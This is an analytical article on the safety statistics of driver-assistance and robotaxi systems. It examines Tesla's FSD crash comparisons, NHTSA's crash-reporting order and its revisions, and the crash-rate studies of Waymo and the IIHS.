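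An invented example shows how much drivers' choices can matter. A fleet covers 100 million miles a year on one class of road. On 90 million easy miles it has 0.3 major collisions per million, and on 10 million hard miles it has 2.0. That makes 27 collisions plus 20, or 0.47 per million overall. Now the owners get a driver-assistance system that is exactly as safe as they are. They use it for half of the easy miles and take over whenever the driving gets hard:

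$$\text{System: } \frac{13.5}{45} = 0.30 \qquad \text{Manual: } \frac{13.5 + 20}{55} = 0.61$$

The system now appears to have a collision rate 51% lower than manual driving, even though the fleet still has 47 collisions and no one is safer.

In the real table, the manual column has thirteen times as many miles as the FSD column, so the hard miles that FSD users drive themselves can raise the manual rate only slightly. Any large bias would require the FSD miles to be unusually easy. Koopman suspects that they are, and mentions reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which also makes driving hard for people.

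Tesla's manual column can also include crashes that FSD caused, if they happened more than five seconds after the driver took over. At the manual rates for each road class, FSD's miles would have produced about 750 major collisions instead of 382. The difference of roughly 370 equals only 3% of the manual collisions. If FSD had caused that many of these late crashes, most of its advantage would disappear. That seems like a lot, since it would nearly double FSD's total, but nobody outside Tesla can check. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing FSD's collision count with the window after a takeover extended to 10 and 30 seconds.

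The cars and owners differ too, because the manual column includes Teslas older than Hardware 4 and owners who never bought FSD. Tesla removed this difference in a separate study of lane changes by including only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. Over seven weeks in late 2025, the study recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones. The rate with FSD was 99% lower, but even in this study, people may have made the awkward lane changes by hand. The study shows that Tesla can limit both columns to the same group of cars. A table of all collisions for that group would be more useful than the one Tesla published.

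### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Epidemiologists often ask how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain away a result. One measure of this is the E-value. Imagine a single hidden condition, "hard driving", that is $a$ times as common in manual miles as in FSD miles and makes a collision $b$ times as likely. The most it can inflate the ratio of the manual rate to the FSD rate is

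$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

The E-value is the number we get by making $a$ and $b$ equal and asking how large they must be to account for the entire observed ratio, $R$. After the road adjustment, $R$ is 0.507/0.262, or 1.93, so

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)} = 1.93 + \sqrt{1.93 \times 0.93} \approx 3.3$$

To explain the gap in crash rates, hard driving would have to be at least 3.3 times as common in manual miles as in FSD miles, and hard miles at least 3.3 times as dangerous as others, though one ratio could be smaller if the other were larger. A slight preference for using FSD in good weather isn't enough.

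In practice the factor would usually have to be stronger, because the formula describes an extreme case in which every manual mile is hard. If 30% of manual miles and 9% of FSD miles were hard, hard miles would need to be about 8.5 times as dangerous as the rest. If the manual share were still 30% but drivers never used FSD for hard miles, hard miles would need to be only 4.1 times as dangerous.

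The gap may be less robust than these numbers suggest, because the E-value assumes one hidden factor and Tesla lists four. If each factor independently inflated the ratio by 18%, together they would explain the whole gap, since $1.18^4$ is about 1.94. An 18% distortion from traffic or time of day seems plausible. The E-value also doesn't account for crashes counted in the wrong column.

The dashboard shows how much collision rates can vary without automation. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America, depending on the road class. The cars are similar, and Tesla uses the same definition of a crash and the same four road classes for both, so the gap evidently comes from different drivers, speeds and street layouts. It is almost as large as the gap between FSD and manual driving. Sorting by road class therefore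 leaves out much of what affects collision rates. This doesn't show that selection explains FSD's advantage, because choosing when to engage FSD is a smaller change than moving to another continent.

Tesla's data show a lower crash rate with FSD. Some of the difference may well be a safety benefit from the software and an attentive driver working together, but the table can't show how much.

### The "US average" and the older cars

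Tesla's publicity relies on a different comparison, with the average American driver. Tesla takes its crash data from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. It divides the miles all US vehicles travel in a year by the estimated number of vehicles in those crashes. In the figures Tesla published in February 2026, nearly 5 million vehicles were in such crashes over 3.3 trillion miles, or one per 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

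A tow is closer to an airbag deployment than a police report is, so this baseline is better than the one in the old Autopilot reports. But it still includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars. Cars often need a tow when no airbag has gone off, and the federal count includes every vehicle in the crash, even one that drove away with a dented bumper. A Tesla with the same damage would not count as having a major collision. Koopman found no correction for this difference.

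The federal sample doesn't divide crashes by road in the way Tesla does, so Tesla borrows the split from its own manually driven cars. If those cars crash 0.42 times as often per highway mile as they do overall, Tesla assumes that the same is true of everybody. By this method it arrived at one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles for the whole country in November 2025, and one per 505,000 miles on other roads. The highway comparison then reduces to

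$$\frac{\text{FSD, highway}}{\text{US, highway}} = \frac{\text{FSD, highway}}{\text{manual Tesla, highway}} \times \frac{\text{manual Tesla, all roads}}{\text{US, all roads}}$$

The first factor on the right is the comparison within Tesla's fleet, and the second is the same for every type of road, so the highway figure contains no information about how Americans drive on highways. The national rate for minor collisions has the same problem, because Tesla calculates it by multiplying the major-collision rate by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own cars, about three to one in the 2025 table.

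Tesla also uses its own oldest vehicles as a stand-in for the average car. These are mainly early Model S and Model X cars without active safety features, and their age is close to the North American average of 12.6 years. In the 2025 data they had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles, or 1.18 per million miles. FSD's crude rate of 0.200 is 83% lower. But newer Teslas driven by hand have a rate of 0.507, so about two-thirds of that drop comes from switching to a newer Tesla, with its safety features and different owner, rather than from using FSD.

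The old cars are also a poor substitute for the national fleet. Koopman points out that they drove 776,000 non-highway miles per major collision, about 50% more than Tesla's figure for the country. They don't record minor collisions, as Tesla's notes explain, yet one of Tesla's tables lists them with zero minor collisions in 70 million highway miles and gives a confidence interval, as if that were a measured result.

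Tesla concedes that its assumptions could push the US average up or down, but argues that the national figure only reinforces the comparison within its own fleet, which it considers the most valid. That is hard to accept, because the size of the claimed advantage depends heavily on the baseline. By mid-2026 Tesla was advertising one major collision per 5.5 million FSD miles, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 8.3 times the US average distance, 6.4 times Tesla's February figure for its older cars, and 2.5 times its February figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. In the 2025 table, adjusting for road type reduces a ratio of 2.5 to 1.9.

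### The Dutch audit

Tesla stopped adding to the 2025 table in October to check the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which was reviewing FSD for approval in Europe. Tesla says the audit took several months and included checking whether each collision was in the right column, removing duplicates and comparing events with telemetry. The audit was worth doing because duplicate crashes were among the errors Tesla cited when it revised its Autopilot figures in 2023. But even if the crash counts are accurate, the table can still compare miles driven in easy conditions with miles driven in hard ones.

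The RDW approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on April 10, 2026. It said that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". Six days later the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, challenged that statement in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. A Tesla policy manager told the Swedish regulators by email that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. Those numbers were for the United States and assumed that Teslas using FSD replaced every vehicle in the country. About 36,000 people died on US roads in 2019, so 32,000 would be nearly nine in ten deaths.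 Tesla's tables count airbag deployments and do not justify a claim about preventing that many deaths.

The Dutch transport minister, Karremans, told parliament that the approval was not based on Tesla's statistics, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026). The RDW also told Reuters that it had not relied on data from Tesla, Sterling reports in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. EVwire reports that the agency did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing and over 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. The agency also used data from recent Tesla models without the system, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

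Presumably many of those 1.8 million km came from Tesla's test cars, because European customers could not yet use FSD. Tesla reports that its testers drove 994,000 miles with FSD and had no major or minor collisions. At the 2025 European rate, ordinary owners driving Teslas manually would have had only about 1.2 collisions over the same distance. Tesla's trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles manually without a collision. The test fleet drove too few miles, and its drivers were too well trained, for us to learn much about the software from its crash record.

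The accounts from Tesla and the RDW can both be true if the RDW helped check the crash table but based its decision on its own tests. In that case, the approval is not an endorsement of the 48% or any other figure in the table. The RDW sealed its safety review as commercially secret at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The public therefore has Tesla's totals and description of the audit, but not the regulator's findings about either.

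That secrecy matters more because of how the review went. Reuters obtained emails in which Tesla disputed the RDW's €365,000 bill and argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. An RDW employee also invited Tesla to suggest how the agency "might adjust or reduce the required effort". The emails concern vehicle tests rather than the crash tables, and Tesla's dispute over the bill doesn't prove the review was weak, but outsiders can't check the review's quality for themselves.

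Since the approval, Tesla has also published crash figures for European customers. In July 2026 it claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than in manual driving, over 65 million km in five countries, according to zecar. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September the distance was 102 million km and the ratio had fallen to 4.1. If the September figure includes both major and minor collisions, and manual Teslas crashed at their 2025 European rate, it is based on only about 18 FSD collisions, which is too few for the ratio or its decline to mean much yet.

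Eight EU countries had allowed the system by October. A committee of member states may vote on EU-wide approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which uses the product's new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

### The senators' letter and the latest rates

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026, citing a Reuters investigation of Tesla's claims. They asked whether the agency had evaluated those claims or requested the crash data behind them, and wanted an answer by July 7, according to Claims Journal (2026). They also urged NHTSA to demand more data from companies. The agency does not appear to have published a reply.

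Senator Markey's office (2026) complains that Tesla compares unlike kinds of crash, compares new cars with the whole US fleet, and has incomplete crash data. The first two are sound objections to the comparison with the US average, but they don't apply to the comparison between FSD and newer Teslas driven by hand. The third could affect both comparisons. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the damage was so severe that the car never sent its data. If this happens equally often with FSD on and off, it makes both crash rates too low but doesn't change the ratio between them. It would still make Teslas look safer than they are relative to the national figure, which comes from police reports.

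According to Carscoops, the Reuters investigation found that Tesla compared its crashes in which airbags deployed with all US crashes, including minor ones. That description fits Tesla's old Autopilot comparison, but Tesla now compares FSD with a baseline of crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

Tesla's overall collision rate for FSD may have worsened since then. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a newsletter critical of the company (Motorhead, 2026), reports that miles per collision have declined in Tesla's own figures. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. That shift would cause some of the decline, because at the 2025 rates for highways and other roads, it would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% even if FSD were as safe on every road as before.

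## The federal crash-reporting order of 2021 and its revisions

Tesla decides what goes into its own safety tables. Since 2021, the Order has also required Tesla and about a hundred other companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. Journalists, politicians and rival companies often use this data to compare companies. NHTSA designed the Order for the narrower purpose of spotting possible defects early enough to investigate them.

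### Why NHTSA wanted new reports

Carmakers already sent NHTSA "early warning" reports before 2021, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why these were of little use for automation. Companies filed them only once a quarter, and they covered a limited set of deaths and injuries. A crash counted only if someone outside the company had alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had Level 2 or automated systems. Small manufacturers could leave out injuries, and companies that only operated automated vehicles did not have to file.

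If a driver using a Level 2 system died after hitting a parked truck, the manufacturer had to report the death only if the family blamed the car. Even then, NHTSA might learn of the death months later from a report that did not mention the automation, and a scrapyard could already have crushed the car.

### How the Order works

NHTSA served the first version of the Order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They included carmakers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia. By May 2026 the list had 106 companies. The Order applies only to listed companies, so private owners and independent dealers don't have to report anything.

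NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires a company to report a crash once it has "notice" of it. Under the order, notice can come from any source in any form, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, and the company need not have verified it. If an owner writes that Autopilot was steering when the car hit a wall and the airbags went off, Tesla must report the crash even if it disputes the owner's account. NHTSA wanted reports while the evidence was fresh, and checking each allegation first would have delayed them. As a result, early reports can be incomplete or wrong. Companies must pass on certain new information they receive later, but they do not have to look for it.

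The order also uses the word "crash" broadly. If a driverless car swerves and causes two other cars to collide, its operator may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the driverless car.

The Order covers crashes in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 2023 and 2025 versions also count failed attempts to switch the system on. A car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a person may have been driving for some time before the impact. A report is therefore not evidence that the automation caused the crash, or even that it was on at impact. NHTSA defends the 30-second window as allowing for the time it takes to hand over control, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is driving.

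In the first version, a company had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle needed a tow or had an airbag deploy, or if the crash involved a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with automated driving systems (ADS) also had to report every other crash monthly, however minor. NHTSA requires more reporting from these companies because their systems do all the driving.

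Companies risk fines for reports that are late, incomplete or untruthful. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, one report filed 90 days late could bring a fine of about $2.5 million. The duty to report fully became a central issue for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which filed incomplete reports about an October 2023 crash with a pedestrian.

### The 2021, 2023 and 2025 versions

NHTSA first amended the Order in August 2021 without changing its substance. It made larger changes in the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and in the third amendment, which took effect in June 2025.

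| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, update on day 10, if involved in any way | 1 day, update on day 10, if involved in any way | 5 days, only if struck |
| Airbag deploys, none of the above | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, none of the above: ADS | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
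| Vehicle towed, none of the above: Level 2 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | No report |
| Any other crash: ADS | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the ADS vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle |
| Any other crash: Level 2 | No report | No report | No report |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | Each reports | One report is enough, unless another company has different information |
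| Nothing to report that month | Nil report | Nil report | No report |
| Later updates | Any important new information | Any important new information | Nine listed items, for five-day reports only |
| Maximum fine per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

Carmakers objected to the one-day deadline from the start. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), called it "overly stringent" and asked for five days. NHTSA (2021) replied that it needed prompt notice of crashes that might justify immediate follow-up, but agreed to allow five days for crashes that involved only a towed vehicle or a deployed airbag. It made that change in the 2023 version, and in 2025 it extended the five-day deadline to all serious crashes.

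NHTSA explained that the one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. There was little point in requiring reports within a day if NHTSA wasn't acting on them that quickly. But the agency now relies on voluntary calls for quick notice of the worst crashes, even though it introduced the Order partly because manufacturers had been inconsistent in notifying it.

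Ending tow-away reports for Level 2 loses more information. NHTSA said it was focusing on the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. If a car using FSD scraped along a guardrail and had to be towed, but no airbag deployed and nobody went to hospital, Tesla had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July. Any count of reported Level 2 crashes that spans June 2025 therefore mixes two definitions of a reportable crash. NHTSA declined to change the 30-second window in 2026 partly on the grounds that a change could make trends harder to compare, but the 2025 revision had already done that.

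The narrower rule on vulnerable road users has a similar effect. Under the earlier versions, a crash in which a Level 2 car swerved around a cyclist and hit a parked van needed a report within one day. Such a crash now needs a report only if someone dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag deploys.

An ADS company must still report a crash with damage below the $1,000 threshold if its vehicle struck something or was the only one involved, so the threshold mainly excludes light knocks from other vehicles. NHTSA wanted to filter out crashes in which someone else hit a stationary car. But a driverless car can contribute to such a crash by stopping unnecessarily, and a series of light rear-end knocks might be the first sign of that problem. NHTSA accepts that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash, but it expects to learn of any problem from more serious crashes, consumer complaints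 and the news.

NHTSA dropped duplicate reports because they added little and sometimes made one crash look like two. Nil reports, in which a company states that it has no new monthly reports or updates to file, are more useful. Without them, NHTSA can't tell a month without crashes from a month in which a company's reporting system failed. A company can face a penalty if its nil report is untrue.

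### The cost of reporting

NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting under the 2025 version of the order, down 39% from 31,319. Eliminating whole categories of report accounts for 5,639 hours of the 12,111-hour drop. The rest comes partly from narrower requirements and partly from new estimates, including NHTSA's expectation that experienced companies now work faster, so the new rules explain only part of the drop.

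The agency assumes that companies spend two hours on each of 9,574 reports and updates a year, at a total cost of about $2.4 million. Those hours equal roughly ten full-time jobs across more than a hundred companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the Texas Department of Transportation raised concerns about the estimates in 2026. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be small for an industry of this size, which weakens the argument for leaving out important data to reduce the burden.

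### Miles and the limits of raw counts

None of the three versions requires companies to report exposure data such as mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice responding to public comments, describes the Order as an "early-warning mechanism" that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA says that adding mileage would change the Order's focus and increase the reporting burden. The agency can request mileage when it investigates a particular problem.

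This is a fair defence of the Order as a way to find individual defects. A single report can justify sending an investigator, whatever the crash rate. In October 2024, for instance, reports under the Order prompted NHTSA to investigate how FSD handles poor visibility in about 2.4 million Teslas, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). But exposure data matter for early warning too, because without them NHTSA can't tell whether a company's reports doubled because its system got worse or because customers used it twice as much.

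Senators Markey and Blumenthal made the strongest request for more data in a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They wanted companies to report miles, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the data behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of events without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. In its May notice, NHTSA had already decided not to require reports of near misses because of the burden.

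Mileage alone would not be enough to rank companies. The number of reports a company files is roughly

$$N = r \times m \times d$$

where $r$ is the true rate of reportable crashes per mile, $m$ is the number of miles driven with the automation on, and $d$ is the company's detection coverage, the share of those miles monitored well enough for it to notice a crash. The Order reveals only $N$.

Take two invented carmakers whose Level 2 systems are equally safe, with 0.3 reportable crashes per million miles:

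| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on (millions) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reportable crashes | 300 | 60 |
| Detection coverage | 95% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 285 | 15 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.285 | 0.075 |

Carmaker A files 19 times as many crash reports as Carmaker B. Dividing by miles driven narrows the gap, but A still looks nearly four times as dangerous because its cars automatically notify it of almost every crash, while B relies mostly on customers to report them.

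Manufacturers can differ widely in their ability to detect crashes. Private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and NHTSA notes that a manufacturer without good telemetry may never hear about a crash, or may hear about it from an owner who doesn't mention the automation. Consumer Reports gives Ford as an example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes independently of NHTSA, found that Ford had programs to collect data on how its BlueCruise system performed but had not designed them to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in Philadelphia when the NTSB contacted it a month afterward.

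Consumer Reports wants to require companies to find and report their cars' crashes if they have the technical ability to monitor them. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, which it said covers information from any source, not just telemetry. But a company may have no source at all, so a carmaker that never builds a way to detect crashes can comply fully with the current rule and show fewer crashes in the public record than one that does.

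*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the news site Electrek, found that Tesla accounted for roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, with nearly 4,000 crashes. This share is hard to interpret because Tesla receives automatic crash alerts and, Lambert believes, its cars drive more Level 2 miles than any other carmaker's. Tesla could therefore file 85% of the reports whether its systems are less safe than its rivals', about as safe, or safer.

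The Electrek count implies about 4,700 Level 2 crashes from all companies since reporting began, but NHTSA's paperwork estimate assumes 3,704 new Level 2 reports every year. NHTSA says its figure is consistent with what it has received under the 2025 rules. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless reporting has risen very steeply.

Researchers also have to clean the data before using it, by matching multiple reports of the same crash and correcting entries in which a company confused a Level 2 system with an automated driving system.

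### Tesla's redactions

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for the automation version, the operating conditions and the narrative in a crash report. According to Lambert, Tesla claims it for all three on virtually every report and has redacted 99.9% of its narratives each year. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

Without the narrative, a reader often cannot tell whether a Tesla drove into a stopped truck or was hit from behind at a red light. Because the version field is also blank, outsiders can't separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes. If they could, they could use the customer FSD mileage that Tesla publishes to calculate a crash rate with the federal 30-second window and compare it with Tesla's own rate, which uses five seconds.

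Tesla argues that these fields contain confidential business information. The Order cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which made such claims easier to defend. Courts had generally expected a company to show that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and NHTSA made that argument in 2017 to withhold the Autosteer data. The Court held that information can qualify as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA therefore states in the Order that it gives no such assurance for any field except these three.

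A company that claims confidentiality still has to justify the claim in a letter, certify it, and bracket the words in the narrative that it considers confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject the claim, but the text stays hidden until the chief counsel decides. Markey and Blumenthal asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much when the agency apparently has the power to refuse. NHTSA had told earlier critics that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential information, and that it would keep reviewing what companies withhold.

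The confidentiality claim is most plausible for software versions, since a competitor could use them to see how each release performs. It is much harder to see how nearly every crash description could be a trade secret when other carmakers publish theirs. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential, which seems right.

### Matching redacted reports to known crashes

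Tesla's redacted reports still include the city, state and month, the vehicle, the type of road, the speed before the crash, and the time in UTC, the international standard. Lambert uses these details to look for the same crash in local news. He converts the time to local time (in summer, 03:15 UTC is 8:15 the previous evening in California), compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome also match.

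A good match between a crash report and local press coverage can reveal that automation was engaged in a crash the press had covered as an ordinary accident. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three further cases from an ongoing investigation of this kind.

The matching method works best for fatal crashes in smaller places, where few crashes could fit the same details. It helps little with the many crashes that never make the news. Even a certain match shows only that the automation was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, not what the system did, whether the driver had already taken over, or whether the system was Autopilot or FSD. Journalists are spending weeks recovering facts that Tesla has already given to the government, and the most important of those facts remain hidden.

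### The inquiry into late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. The agency had identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had filed many of them in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

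On October 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which included the numbers of more than a hundred reports that NHTSA suspected were late. Some of the numbers are consecutive, such as 9709 through 9715, as we would expect from batch filing. NHTSA also mentioned possible faults in the cars' communication modules. It asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and for confirmation that Tesla had finished searching its older data for missed crashes.

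For each report, the agency first asked when Tesla received notice of the crash. That date could decide whether Tesla broke the rules, because the deadline runs from notice rather than from the crash. If a fault kept the data from reaching Tesla, and nobody else told the company about the crash, a report filed six months after the crash might still be on time. Tesla would have a much weaker defence if the data had been on its servers. At current rates, fines for a hundred reports that were each 90 days late would exceed the cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

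NHTSA also asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not support, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. *The Independent* had covered that crash in September 2025, when Tesla blamed a drunk driver. These questions test whether Tesla follows the broad definition of notice, under which an allegation can count as notice.

Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding, imposed a fine or closed the audit. Whatever caused the delays, anyone who downloaded the crash data before the late reports arrived undercounted Tesla's crashes. They could not have known this from the monthly totals, because a month with missing reports looks the same as a month with fewer crashes.

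### Renewal and a permanent rule

The current version of the Order runs from April 2025 to April 2028, unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. The agency also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. Its last approval, from March 2023, covered three years. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on a renewal and received fourteen, four of them from one person. Most supported continuing the Order but wanted changes. The carmakers' association asked for five business days to report crashes instead of five calendar days, one commenter wanted to exempt Level 2 altogether, and others wanted someone to verify the reports independently.

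NHTSA rejected all of these requests in May and submitted the Order for renewal without changes. It wrote that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations, and that verification would delay information it needed quickly. The second reason is weaker, because NHTSA could take the initial report within five days and have someone audit a sample later.

NHTSA also plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation. Before the 2025 revision, it had said that the proposal would consider requiring "deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled", according to the law firm Honigman. Those figures would fill the largest gap in the data. But the 2025 revision cut reporting, and in its May 2026 notice NHTSA mentioned the planned regulation without promising to include mileage. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have published a proposal.

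NHTSA also wants federal requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. If it succeeds but doesn't require companies to report mileage, the public could lose some of the exposure data that California now collects.

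## Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Anyone can calculate a crash rate by combining those miles with Waymo's federal crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did this with its own method in July 2026, so there are now two sets of results to compare.

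### How Waymo does the comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of those miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. Waymo publishes these totals along with files listing each crash it counted, so that others can repeat the calculations.

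The human baselines come from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Rates are per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference | Added for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Yes |
| Airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | No |
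| Airbag deploys in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | No |

In the first row, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The human rate in the second row is uncorrected, and Waymo's rate is still 82% lower.

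Waymo also adjusts for location within each city. It divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there. The adjustment can be large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driverless fleet in San Francisco that first drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate weighted to match its driving rose to more than 30% above the county average. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages.

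Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own fleet and for human drivers. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the 1.9 figure as the baseline would make a fleet of average safety look about 70% worse than human drivers.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if a Waymo stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo's crash count won't include the collision.

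Waymo's researchers developed the method in a series of journal papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles and found a police-reported crash rate 55% lower than that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

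That pattern has held. Over the 271 million miles, Waymo's baseline predicts 404 intersection crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 15. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, and they now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The overall results have barely changed since 220 million miles, when Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag-deployment crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes overall than the baseline.

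### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports on automated systems from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many described a crash that had already been reported, because companies file updates, General Motors repeated each report from its subsidiary Cruise, and the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers repeated Waymo's reports. Removing the repeats left 977 incidents.

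The researchers then dropped 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event did not count as a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736.

Most of the 736 crashes were very minor, and human drivers would never have reported them. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted the maybes as reportable, which raises the automated cars' crash rate, for a total of 159, or 22%.

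Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159, and 64 of those happened with nobody at the wheel:

$$\frac{64}{49.96 \text{ million miles}} = 1.28 \text{ per million}$$

Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 crash involvements over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
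|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo has had too few crashes in Austin to support a comparison there yet. It had two, and the human rate predicts 1.9 over the same mileage. (The paper's text rounds the difference to 3%, while IIHS's news release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%.) Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than people did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the overall result from 68% to 67%.

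### Why San Francisco looks different

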